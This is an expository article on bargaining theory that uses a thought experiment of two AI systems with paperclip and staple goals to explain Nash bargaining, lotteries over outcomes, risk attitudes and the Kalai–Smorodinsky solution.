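# Lotteries in bargaining between agents with incompatible values

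## What are two agents with incompatible values bargaining over?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies what two parties will agree on, or ought to agree on, when both can gain from a deal but each would prefer a different one. Its textbook cases concern money, land and other things that people can share, where a deal somewhere in the middle usually suits both sides. But two agents may want such different things that any compromise is worse for both than a fair chance of getting everything. They may then do better with a lottery, an agreement to let a random draw with stated odds choose among outcomes. Economists and political scientists have long studied such cases, and writers on AI have used them to ask how AI systems with different goals might settle a conflict.

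### Paperclips and staples

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a post to the futurist mailing list SL4, Dai (2008) described two AI systems with very simple goals. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function, but for staples. They cannot both succeed, since that would take 120% of the universe. Splitting the universe evenly gives each AI a utility of 0, the same as receiving nothing, because 50% falls short of both targets.

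The 60% target matters only because two such shares add up to more than 100%. If the targets were 50% each, or 70% and 30%, some division would satisfy both AIs and they would have no conflict. A share below the target is worthless to its owner, so if the paperclip AI takes 60%, the staple AI gains nothing from the remaining 40%.

This looks like a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but Dai pointed out that it is not one. Both AIs can lose. They both lose if each converts half of the universe, and they both lose if they fight a war so destructive that neither can reach its target afterwards. They therefore share an interest in avoiding those outcomes, and this shared interest gives them a reason to negotiate at all. (Dai himself wanted to know whether two such AIs would merge into one, and he concluded that they might refuse to merge into an agent that is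 rational by the usual standard.)

### What the numbers mean

The 1s and 0s are utilities in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded the modern theory, gives a compact version. His Mr. Smith may know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, or he may know only that a coin toss will decide between a Buick and a Cadillac. Suppose that Smith can rank all such prospects, certain and uncertain, and that his ranking meets a few conditions of consistency. Then there is a way to attach a number u to every prospect so that better prospects have higher numbers and

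u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

An agent of this kind is an expected-utility maximiser: it ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. If u describes an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Multiplying all the staple AI's utilities by a thousand would not change any of its choices. So although both AIs assign success a utility of 1, nothing in the example implies that success is worth as much to one as to the other.

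Utilities measure how an agent compares an outcome with a gamble between two others. Both AIs here care only about whether they succeed or fail, so if success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, an agent's expected utility is its probability of success. A prospect worth 0.45 to the paperclip AI is exactly as good, by its own preferences, as a 45% chance of reaching its target.

### From shares of the universe to pairs of utilities

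Nash represented a negotiation as a graph. Each agreement open to the two parties is a point whose coordinates are its utility to each party, and these points together form the feasible set. A universe can be divided between paperclips and staples in infinitely many ways, but these divisions produce only three points. With the paperclip AI's utility written first, the points are (1, 0) if paperclips reach 60%, (0, 1) if staples do, and (0, 0) if neither does.

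Once the graph is complete, the theory makes no further use of the paperclips. It treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same feasible set and the same consequences of failure, however different they are physically. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008), a survey of the field, notes that critics have objected to this feature. But it fits the two AIs well, because they are bargaining over chances of success and neither wants territory for its own sake.

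The other ingredient is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities the parties expect if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs stresses that either party can bring about this point alone, while every other point on the graph requires both to agree. Neither party will accept an agreement that gives it less than its disagreement utility.

Suppose that the two AIs will fight if they fail to agree. Dai gave no numbers for such a war, so the ones here are added to his example. The paperclip AI wins with probability 0.6 and the staple AI with probability 0.4. The winner has enough left to reach its target with probability 0.75. If they fight, the paperclip AI therefore reaches its target with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the staple AI with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. In the remaining quarter of cases, neither does. The disagreement point is (0.45, 0.30).

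*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses payoffs of the same form for two states that fight over territory. The states expect p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the first state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the territory's value that fighting destroys. Setting p = 0.6 and d = 0.25 gives 0.45 and 0.30 again. For AIs that each need a target share of the universe, however, the 0.75 has to be the probability that enough survives for the winner to reach its target. If every war destroyed exactly a quarter of the universe, the winner would still hold 75%, which is more than it needs, and war would be worth 0.6 and 0.4 to the two AIs.

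Nash's 1950 paper covers a simpler case than a fight. Neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent, so if they fail to agree, they simply part ways. Other treatments, such as the lecture notes *Bargaining* for ordinary two-player games, set the disagreement point at what each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. For the AIs, those guaranteed values could be much lower than 0.45 and 0.30 if either can ruin the universe out of spite. The running example makes the milder assumption that both sides know what war would be like, agree on the odds, and treat the two numbers as fixed.

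### No sure outcome beats war for both

An agreement is better than war for both sides only if it gives the paperclip AI more than 0.45 and the staple AI more than 0.30. A sure outcome gives each of them either 0 or 1, so the only one that meets both conditions is (1, 1), which needs 120% of the universe.

| Outcome | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Who prefers it to war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips reach 60% | 1 | 0 | Paperclip AI only |
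| Staples reach 60% | 0 | 1 | Staple AI only |
| Neither reaches 60% (an even split, for instance) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| War | 0.45 | 0.30 | – |

The even split, which most people would propose first, is the one peaceful outcome that both AIs reject.

The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible points at which neither party can gain without the other losing. In the table, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the frontier and (0, 0) does not. The war point is also feasible, since the parties can always fail to agree. As long as only sure outcomes are available, the war point lies on the frontier too, because moving from war to any peaceful division hurts at least one side. A war that leaves both AIs with nothing a quarter of the time therefore counts as efficient, which suggests that something may be missing from the list of agreements.

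The missing agreements are lotteries, which the theory includes by assuming that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The sure outcomes alone do not form a convex set, because the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and no division of the universe is worth 0.5 to anybody. Nash assumed convexity because the parties can reach any point on the line between two agreements by randomising between them with suitable odds. He also remarked that the two parties might strike a fair bargain by letting chance pick which of them gains.

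Kıbrıs separates this assumption into two claims, that the parties can agree on lotteries and that each party values a lottery at its expected utility. In his example, a couple who cannot decide between the park and the movies on Sunday can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of their own values for the park and the movies.

Once the parties allow lotteries, the payoffs they can reach are the convex hull of those they could reach without them, meaning the smallest convex set that contains those payoffs. For the two AIs, this is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The war point lies well inside the triangle, so some lotteries are better for both sides than war. Without lotteries, the example falls outside the standard theory, because Nash considered only situations in which both parties could gain from a deal.

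### Where bad compromises come from

Conflicts over resources do not generally look like this. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that under fairly ordinary conditions there is always some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. In its example, two people must divide $100. Either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Such splits exist because fighting is wasteful, and the parties can share what they save by avoiding it.

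By the same reasoning, the two AIs could compromise if each valued its share of the universe in proportion to the share's size. If war destroys a quarter of everything, it is worth (0.45, 0.30), as before. But any division that gives the paperclip AI between 45% and 70% of the universe, including an even split, is now better than war for both. Compromise therefore fails in Dai's example because of how the value of a share depends on its size, not because of the strength of the two sides or the destruction war causes.

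Diminishing returns make compromise better still. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a race between the United States and China in which each has an even chance of winning. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so the race is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee it 5,000. On a utility scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, the race is worth 0.5 to each country and the split about 0.92.

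Fearon had to assume that the parties can divide the thing in dispute as finely as they like, and that they like an even split at least as much as an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Bad compromises appear when either assumption fails.

Some goods are indivisible. Fearon's example is the throne of Spain, which only one prince can occupy, and Powell cites work by the political scientist Ron Hassner on sacred places that rival groups regard as impossible to share. In such cases the graph has no intermediate points. Fearon doubted that this happens often between states, because their disputes tend to involve many issues and a state that gives way on one can be compensated with something else, as France was when it sold Louisiana. That is a reasonable argument about states, but it assumes that the parties want more than one thing. The staple AI values only staples, so nothing else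 can compensate it for a shortage of them.

In Dai's own example, the problem is a threshold. The universe is perfectly divisible, but a share is worth nothing to either side until it reaches 60%. A milder case is an investor who wants control of a firm and may have little use for 49% of the votes.

Increasing returns to scale spoil a compromise more gradually. Suppose each AI must use a fifth of the universe to build a factory before it can make anything, and values its output in proportion to the amount. An AI that owns everything can turn 80% of the universe into its product. With half of the universe it can convert only 30%, which is worth 30/80 = 0.375 of the full prize, because a split requires the two sides to build two factories. On a utility graph this looks the same as a taste for gambling. Fearon compared a leader with such a taste to a compulsive gambler and thought that few heads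 of state had ever fitted the description. His doubt does not apply to the factory case, because the effect comes entirely from the technology and the agent has no love of risk.

Finally, a mixture can spoil what each side values. A zoo that can afford either a lion or an eagle does not want half of each. If two AIs agreed to fill the universe with an object halfway between a paperclip and a staple, it would probably count as neither. They could avoid this problem by making paperclips and staples separately, though they would still run into their thresholds. But separation is not always possible. Everyone in a country lives under the same law, for example. Fearon mentions abortion as a domestic issue that may not allow compromise, though he did not find the example wholly convincing. His hesitation is reasonable, since legislatures do pass intermediate laws on abortion. Such a law could still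 be a bad compromise in the present sense, depending on how much of what each side cares about survives in it.

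## When is a coin flip better for both sides than a split?

Thresholds, fixed costs and spoiled mixtures all make the Pareto frontier dip inward in the middle, where the compromises lie. A lottery between outcomes on either side of the dip can give both sides higher expected utility than those compromises. Where the frontier has no dip, a lottery adds nothing, and an ordinary split is often much better.

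### How lotteries fill in the feasible set

When the two AIs agree on a lottery, they choose a probability p that paperclips reach 60% and a probability q that staples do. The lottery is worth p to the paperclip AI and q to the staple AI. They can choose any p and q that add up to no more than 1, so the possible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The argument does not depend on these simple utilities. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, sets it out for agents who must allocate a number of indivisible items. Let v and w be the pairs of utilities from two allocations, and let a lottery choose v with probability λ and w otherwise. Each agent values the lottery at its expected utility, so the lottery corresponds to the point

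λv + (1 − λ)w.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight line from w to v. A lottery over more than two outcomes gives an average of their points, weighted by probability. The convex hull of a set consists of exactly these averages, so lotteries reach every point of the hull and no point outside it. A lottery cannot give both AIs a 60% chance, for instance, because the two chances add up to at most 100%.

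How much both sides gain from a coin flip depends on how bad the compromise is. Suppose a share between 40% and 60% is worth 0.2 to each AI instead of nothing. A paperclip victory that leaves 40% for staples is then worth (1, 0.2), a staple victory (0.2, 1) and an even split (0.2, 0.2). A coin flip between the two victories is worth 0.6 to each side, three times as much as the even split. Peitler uses a family of similar examples, in which the loser gets x and the coin flip gives each side (1 + x)/2. The flip's advantage over the even split is (1 − x)/2, which shrinks to zero as x approaches 1. The flip is never better for both sides than a certain victory for one of them, because the winner would prefer the certain victory.

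The two sides must also share a single draw. Suppose each AI controls half of the universe and tosses its own coin to decide which product to make there. Half the time the coins disagree and neither product reaches 60%, so each AI succeeds with probability 0.25 instead of 0.5. If each chooses paperclips with probability p, their chances of success are (p², (1 − p)²), a point below the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) whenever 0 < p < 1. This matters for the model in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which covers cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate. In his basic bargaining model, each player randomises independently, and he treats the resulting feasible set as convex. The set is convex when each player's actions contribute separately to everybody's utility and the contributions add up, which he assumes for many of his results. It is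 not convex for the two AIs, because the value of one half of the universe depends on what the other half contains.

### Two outcomes are enough

The parties never need to mix more than two outcomes to reach the frontier, so they can avoid agreements that mix dozens of outcomes and would be awkward to write down. Suppose a lottery gives some probability to each of three outcomes whose points form a triangle. The average lies strictly inside the triangle, so a different mixture of the same outcomes lies above and to the right of it and is better for both sides. The original lottery was therefore not on the frontier. If the three points lie on one line, the two at the ends can produce the same average without the third. The same reasoning applies to four or more outcomes.

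War between the two AIs is itself a lottery over three outcomes, since a quarter of the time neither AI succeeds. An agreed draw can drop that third outcome and share out its 25 percentage points. A draw at 60 to 40 is worth (0.60, 0.40), for example, and any draw that gives paperclips a chance strictly between 45% and 70% is better for both AIs than war. (The geometry does not pick one of these draws, which takes a theory of bargaining.)

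A point below the frontier can require a lottery over three outcomes, as war does here. *Unified Halo-Independent Formalism From Convex Hulls for Direct Dark Matter Searches* (2017), a physics paper, sets out two theorems about this in an appendix. By Carathéodory's theorem, three points are always enough on a two-dimensional graph. By the Fenchel–Eggleston theorem, two are enough if the original set consists of at most two connected pieces. So if the value of a share changes smoothly with its size, two outcomes are enough for every point in the hull, because the possible divisions form one unbroken curve. The AIs' three sure outcomes are isolated points, and so form three pieces, which means the second theorem does not apply to them.

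When two people bargain over many separate things, a lottery may only have to decide one of them, so its outcomes need not be total victory and total defeat. In a numerical example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and each values a collection at the sum of its parts. One efficient swap makes Bill better off by 12 and Jack by 5. The next efficient swap is the same except that Bill keeps the ball, and the gains are 14 and 4. To get expected gains between these, they can agree on the other eight objects and toss a coin for the ball.

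### When value grows faster or slower than the share

The choice between a split and a coin flip depends on how the two sides value their shares. If each side values a share s at s^a, where a is positive, then getting everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0. A fair coin flip for everything is therefore worth 0.5 to each side whatever a is, while an even split is worth 0.5^a.

| Exponent a | Even split, to each side | Fair coin for everything, to each side | Shape of the frontier without lotteries |
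|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Bends inward |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Straight |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | Bulges outward |

With a = 2, doubling a share quadruples its value, so half of the universe is worth only a quarter of the whole and both sides prefer the coin flip. With a = 1/2, the first half of the universe is worth much more than the second, so both sides prefer the split. With a = 1, they are indifferent between the two.

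The last column of the table gives the general condition. A lottery between two divisions lies on the straight line between their points, so it improves on the sure divisions only if part of that line passes above the frontier. This requires the frontier to bend inward somewhere. If the frontier is straight or bulges outward along its whole length, the convex hull has the same frontier as the original set, so lotteries offer no improvement.

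A small change in values can therefore reverse the answer. Suppose each AI in Dai's example wants up to 60% of the universe and values smaller shares in proportion, so that 30% is worth 0.5. As before, each AI needs 60% to be fully satisfied, and they cannot both get it. But half of the universe is now worth 50/60 ≈ 0.83 to each, while a coin flip for everything is worth only 0.5. An observer who knew only that each AI had a target of 60% could not tell which agreement they should make.

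Diminishing returns for just one party can be enough to make a lottery worse than a split. Treutlein describes two agents, Alice with 10 units of resources and Bob with 5, who can each spend on their own goals or on the other's. Alice gets one unit of utility for every unit of resources that either of them spends on her goals. Bob has diminishing returns, so he gets √(2r) units of utility when one agent spends r units on his goals, and his total utility is the sum of what he gets from each agent's spending. If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, both are better off, with Alice getting 11 and Bob getting 4.

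A draw for everything would do much worse, because no such lottery leaves both Alice and Bob better off than no deal. Having all 15 units spent on the winner's goals is worth 15 to Alice if she wins and about 7.63 to Bob if he wins. Alice needs at least a two-thirds chance of winning to match the 10 she has without a deal. That leaves Bob with at most a one-third chance, worth about 2.54, which is less than he has without a deal.

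Two sides can also compromise on how to use resources instead of dividing them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom, and both value their goal in proportion to the resources spent on it. If they can design a society that is nearly ideal by both standards and build it in both galaxies, each gets almost twice as much value as from their own galaxy alone. The frontier then bulges outward even though both value resources linearly. A coin flip for both galaxies would give each person, on average, no more than they had at the start.

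### One side likes gambles and the other does not

The two sides may also differ in how they value shares. Suppose the first party values its share s at s², and the second values the remainder at √(1 − s). An even split is worth 0.25 to the first and 0.71 to the second. A fair coin flip for everything is worth 0.5 to each. Neither agreement is efficient, and the best lotteries are less obvious.

The frontier without lotteries runs from (0, 1), where the second party has everything, to (1, 0). It bends inward until the first party's share reaches two-thirds, and bulges outward after that. To find the hull, rest a straight edge on the point (0, 1) and lower it until it just touches the curve on the other side of the dent. The two slopes must agree where it touches:

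(1 − √(1 − s)) / s² = 1 / (4s√(1 − s)).

The left side of the equation is the downward slope of the straight edge, and the right side is the downward slope of the curve. Substituting w = √(1 − s) reduces the equation to 4w = 1 + w, so w = 1/3 and s = 8/9. The useful lotteries are therefore those between giving the second party everything, at (0, 1), and giving the first party eight-ninths, at (0.79, 0.33).

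A fair coin flip between these outcomes is worth 0.40 to the first party and 0.67 to the second. A sure division worth 0.40 to the first party has to give it about 63% of the universe, and the rest is worth only 0.61 to the second.

The draw works because it treats the two parties differently. The first party gets either eight-ninths of the prize or nothing, which suits its preference for large shares. The second party gets either the whole prize or a ninth, so it is never left with nothing, and it values the ninth at a third of the whole prize. A coin flip for the whole prize is worth 0.50 to each party. A sure division that is worth 0.50 to the first party is worth 0.54 to the second, and the right lottery raises the second party's value to 0.58 while keeping the first party's at 0.50.

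Lotteries help over a wider range than the part of the frontier that bends inward. The inward bend ends where the first party's share is two-thirds, which is worth 0.44 to it, but lotteries remain better than sure divisions until the straight edge touches the curve, where the first party's share is worth 0.79 to it. Beyond that point sure divisions are best, so the two sides have no use for a lottery if the first party is strong enough to refuse anything worth less than 0.79.

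### Two reasons to refuse a lottery

An agent that values a share s of the universe at √s will not exchange half of the universe for an even chance of all of it, because the second half would add less to what it has than the first. It would accept a 75% chance of everything, which has an expected utility of 0.75, compared with about 0.71 for a certain half. The agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, although people call it risk-averse. Its utility function already accounts for its dislike of risk, so deducting something more for that dislike would count it twice.

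An agent may also be averse to risk in utility itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed and defended a theory that allows for this, called risk-weighted expected utility. If a gamble gives a prize worth 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, the agent values it at r(p), where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. An expected-utility maximiser has r(p) = p, while a cautious agent might have r(p) = p² and so value an even chance of the prize at only 0.25.

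Suppose two agents each value a share s of the whole at s^1.5. Getting everything is then worth 1 to each, and an even split is worth about 0.35. By the standard theory, a coin flip for everything is worth 0.5, so both should prefer it to the split. But if they weight a chance p as p², the flip is worth only 0.25 and both prefer the split. Each would need at least a 59.5% chance of getting everything to prefer a draw, and their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so no such draw suits both.

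The construction of the hull fails for these agents because it assumes that each agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. That assumption puts all lotteries between two outcomes on a straight line. If the agents instead weight a probability p as p², a lottery that gives the first agent everything with probability p, and the second agent everything otherwise, is worth (p², (1 − p)²). As p varies, these points trace the same inward-bending curve that the two AIs produced by tossing separate coins. Lotteries therefore no longer make the feasible set convex, so Nash's theory, which assumes convexity, does not apply as it stands.

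The agents also break one of the conditions from which Nash derives utilities, that a random mixture of two equally good prospects is exactly as good as either. Let an agent value a share at s² and weight a chance p as p². It is indifferent between half of the universe for certain and a fair coin for everything, because both are worth 0.25 to it. Now let a second coin decide which of these it gets. The agent ends up with everything a quarter of the time, with half of the universe half of the time, and otherwise with nothing. Under Buchak's theory the agent weights its 75% chance of getting at least 0.25 and then its 25% chance of getting the further 0.75:

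0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.19.

The agent ranks the mixture below both of the options it combines. This violates the independence axiom, the rule that mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, must not change which one the agent prefers. Orthodox decision theorists consider this violation a fault in the agent. Buchak argues in the agent's defence that a reasonable agent may care about how its prospects are spread between good and bad outcomes as well as about their average.

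In practice, it could be hard to tell a risk-weighting agent from an expected-utility maximiser. When choosing between a sure share and a chance of everything, the agent that values a share at s^1.5 and weights chances as p² makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser that values a share at s^0.75 and so has diminishing returns. Their choices differ when the loser also gets something. In place of an even chance of getting either everything or half, the expected-utility maximiser would need at least 74% of the universe for certain, while the risk-weighting agent would settle for 64%. A negotiator who had inferred the risk-weighting agent's utilities from simpler choices would make the wrong predictions about such a lottery.

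These considerations don't make war better than a lottery in the original example. If the two AIs weight chances as p², war is worth 0.45² = 0.20 to the paperclip AI and 0.30² = 0.09 to the staple AI. A lottery with 60 to 40 odds is worth 0.36 and 0.16, so both still prefer it. War is also a gamble, and any agent that wants to succeed prefers the gamble with the higher chance of success. Risk aversion in utility makes an agent refuse a lottery only when it has a safe alternative worth having, and a 50% share is worth nothing to either AI.

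An agent can also object to the draw itself, or welcome it. Peitler points out that losing might bother a person less after a public coin toss than after a decision that favoured the other side. Uncertainty also causes delay, since neither AI can start building factories until it knows who has won, but holding the draw early would avoid much of this. Expected-utility theory can handle such effects if the description of each outcome includes them, so that "staples after a fair draw" and "staples by decree" are different outcomes with different utilities. The parties then build the hull from the corrected points. The lines between points stay straight if the draw reduces utility by a fixed amount, but they bend if the reduction varies with the odds.

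### Linear, concave or convex?

Whether advanced agents would want lotteries depends on how they value large amounts of resources, and the arguments about this are speculative. Forethought thinks it plausible that people's values will be roughly linear after superintelligent AI arrives, meaning that twice the resources would be worth about twice as much to them. People will then be extremely rich and will soon have all the ordinary comforts they want, so if they value anything in proportion to its quantity, they will spend most of their wealth on it.

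In one of its examples, a person's utility is the square root of the dollars they spend on basic goods, plus 0.025 for every dollar they spend on something they value linearly, such as simulations of themselves. (A tiny third term, for goods that everybody values, makes no difference here.) The person spends the first $400 on basic goods and everything else on simulations. If two such people, with no other wealth, divide $1 million evenly, each gets a utility of 12,510. A coin flip for the whole sum gives each an expected utility of 12,505. The split is better by 5, as it would be for any larger sum. When so much is at stake, these people are close to indifferent between a split and a coin flip, so small practical matters, such as the cost of holding the draw, could determine which they prefer.

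Forethought also argues that selection favours linear values. People with diminishing returns prefer safe holdings, so they may trade away large but uncertain resources in distant space, which somebody else may already occupy, for guaranteed resources near Earth. Over time, people with linear values would come to own most of the resources. The same logic seems to count against values that grow faster than resources. An agent that values a share s at s² would give up a guaranteed half of the universe for a 40% chance of all of it, since 0.40 is more than 0.25. Agents that make such trades lose resources on average, although a few become very rich. Over enough time, trade should therefore favour linear values over both alternatives. Two AI systems that meet in a single conflict may not have gone through this selection.

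Forethought is very uncertain about this. It also considers other preferences, including several kinds of diminishing returns, values that rise to a fixed amount and then stop, and spending fixed fractions of one's wealth on different goods, as people tend to do now. Its analysis is also about what people will want, and an AI system's goals could take a different form, such as a threshold.

The way goods are produced can also make a coin flip better for both sides. If two AIs must each build a factory before they can make anything, both prefer the coin flip to an even split, because a split requires two factories instead of one. This holds even if each AI values its product strictly in proportion to the amount. They could avoid the lottery by sharing one factory and dividing its output, if the factory can make both products and each AI trusts the other to run it.

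## Which lottery would the two sides agree on?

Both AIs prefer a lottery to war if it gives paperclips a chance between 45% and 70%, but within that range every percentage point one gains comes from the other. Nash set out to show that a few reasonable conditions leave only one possible answer. He imagined two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and asked what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each.

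### Four conditions and a formula

Nash's theory takes a convex feasible set and a disagreement point and picks one point in the set as the solution, which must meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: no feasible point is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the graph looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable and the solution is not among them, the solution stays the same.
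- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of either party's utility scale does not change the agreement.

Scale invariance is built into the utilities Nash used, so he did not list it as a separate assumption. Symmetry expresses the idea that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining. He defended independence by imagining two people who would settle on a certain bargain if they could choose from a large set. They should be willing to promise in advance not to make some of the other bargains, and the promise should not change what they settle on.

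Scale invariance means that the size of a person's stake has no effect on the agreement, which people may find odd. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, consider two risk-neutral people dividing a cake that is worth 1 euro to one of them. Under Nash's theory, they divide it the same way whether it is worth 1 euro or 1,000 euros to the other.

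Only one rule meets all four conditions. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point, the parties should choose the feasible point that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

considering only points at which neither does worse than without a deal. This point is the Nash bargaining solution. The restriction matters because two losses also have a positive product. An even split of the universe leaves the two AIs 0.45 and 0.30 worse off than war, and the product of those losses is 0.135, which is higher than any agreement they would both accept can achieve.

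To prove this, we can choose the utility scales so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the highest product of utilities is (1, 1). Every feasible point then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If one lay above it, a lottery giving that point a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would also be feasible and would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along that line. If every point in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra points leaves (1, 1) available, so by independence it is also the solution to the original problem.

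Lotteries also guarantee that only one point has the highest product. Suppose two points tie, giving the parties gains of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂). A fair coin flip between them has a higher product than either, and the difference is

(a₁ − b₁)(b₂ − a₂) / 4.

Only one point can have the highest product of the two parties' gains. Suppose two different points tied for the highest product. Since their products are equal, one point must be better for the first party and the other for the second, so a coin flip between them has a higher product than either. The set of possible agreements is convex and therefore contains the coin flip, so neither of the tied points could have had the highest product.

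### The odds for paperclips and staples

If paperclips win the draw with probability p, the paperclip AI gains p − 0.45 compared with war. The staple AI gets 1 − p instead of 0.30, so it gains 0.70 − p. The Nash solution maximises

(p − 0.45)(0.70 − p).

The two gains always add up to 0.25, so their product is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.575. The AIs therefore agree on a lottery that gives paperclips a 57.5% chance and staples a 42.5% chance. Each AI is 12.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than in a war, and in Nash's account this increase is the value to each of the opportunity to bargain.

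The product of the two gains changes little near its maximum. It is 0.0156 at the Nash solution and 0.0150 for a 60 to 40 draw. The AIs might find the 60 to 40 draw more natural because it matches their odds of winning the war, but Nash's conditions exclude it because it gives the paperclip AI a gain of 0.15 and the staple AI only 0.10.

A stronger position in war gets a party better odds in the lottery because it can refuse more offers. Suppose the paperclip AI's chance of winning rises from 60% to 80%, and the winner still has a 75% chance of reaching its target. War is then worth 0.60 to the paperclip AI and 0.15 to the staple AI. Both sides would now accept any lottery that gives paperclips between a 60% and an 85% chance, and the Nash solution moves to the middle of the new range, 72.5%.

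More generally, let w be the paperclip AI's chance of winning the war and s the chance that enough survives for the winner to reach its target. The solution is

p = 0.5 + s(w − 0.5).

If war did no damage, s would be 1 and the draw would have the same odds as the war. If war were certain to ruin both sides, s would be 0 and the draw would be a fair coin flip, however strong the paperclip AI was. In the running example, a 20-point advantage in the odds of winning the war gives a 15-point advantage in the draw. A party can also improve its odds by making war worse for the other side. If the paperclip AI could reduce the staple AI's value of war from 0.30 to 0.20 without affecting its own, its chance of winning the draw would rise from 57.5% to 62.5%. The solution treats the two sides equally only after taking the disagreement point as given, so anyone who thinks military strength should not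 count will not find it fair.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Critics of Nash's theory have mostly attacked the independence condition. Suppose an outside constraint prevents any lottery from giving staples more than a 42.5% chance. The Nash solution is still available, so it does not change. But the staple AI has lost every agreement it would have preferred to the solution, while the paperclip AI could still get a 70% chance. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson, who asked why a compromise should not move against a party when the set of agreements shrinks at that party's expense.

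Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution in 1975 that does change with the cap. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any agreement the other would accept. In the original example, each AI could gain at most 0.25, so each gets half of that and the answer is again 57.5%. With the cap, the staple AI could gain at most 0.125. Each AI then gets two-thirds of its largest possible gain, and the odds become about 61.7% to 38.3%.

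Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with the requirement that neither party should lose when more agreements become available, provided the best result each could hope for stays the same. The earlier example of two parties dividing a prize shows what this implies for lotteries. One party values its share s at s², and so likes gambles, while the other values the remainder at √(1 − s). Suppose that failing to agree is worth 0 to both.

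| Solution | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.64, 0.45) | (0.59, 0.50) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.52, 0.52) | (0.54, 0.54) |

Without lotteries, the Nash solution gives the first party 80% of the prize. With lotteries, it gives that party a 75% chance of eight-ninths of the prize, and otherwise the second party gets everything. The first party, which likes gambles, is worse off when lotteries are allowed. Some lotteries would be better for both parties than the 80% division, but the Nash solution with lotteries is not one of them. If the parties expect to reach the Nash solution, the first should oppose allowing lotteries.

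Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both sides gain from allowing lotteries. A lottery cannot be worth more to a party than the best outcome it might produce. So in a problem like this one, where no outcome is worse than no deal, lotteries do not change each party's best possible result. The monotonicity condition then ensures that neither party loses.

The two AIs do not have to choose between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, because both give them the same odds. So does the egalitarian solution, which equalises their gains, but its answer depends on treating success as worth 1 to both AIs. If the staple AI's scale ran from 0 to 2 instead, equal gains would mean giving paperclips a chance of about 61.7%, although neither AI's preferences would have changed.

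### When the sides cannot use a lottery

Suppose now that the winner's leftovers have some value to the loser, so that a paperclip victory is worth (1, 0.4) and a staple victory (0.4, 1). If the two sides fail to agree, each gets 0. The Nash product is 0.4 for either victory, so the formula ranks them equally. A fair coin flip between them is worth 0.7 to each side and has a higher product, 0.49.

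*Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) contains a similar example with two travellers, who each face a cost of 8 if they do not coordinate. One plan reduces their costs by 4 and 3, the other by 3 and 4, and the product of the reductions is 12 for both plans. A fair lottery between the plans reduces each traveller's expected cost by 3.5, which gives a product of 12.25. The paper uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that no other lottery over the travellers' options has a higher product. The lottery raises the product only slightly here because each plan reduces the two travellers' costs by almost the same amount.

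Ties are rare, but without lotteries, near-ties cause trouble too. If a paperclip victory is worth 0.41 to the staple AI instead of 0.40, its product is 0.41 and the Nash formula selects it outright. The staple AI loses because it minds losing slightly less. A tiny error in measuring one side's preferences can therefore decide who gets the universe. With lotteries, the same change moves the odds of a paperclip victory only from 50% to about 51.4%.

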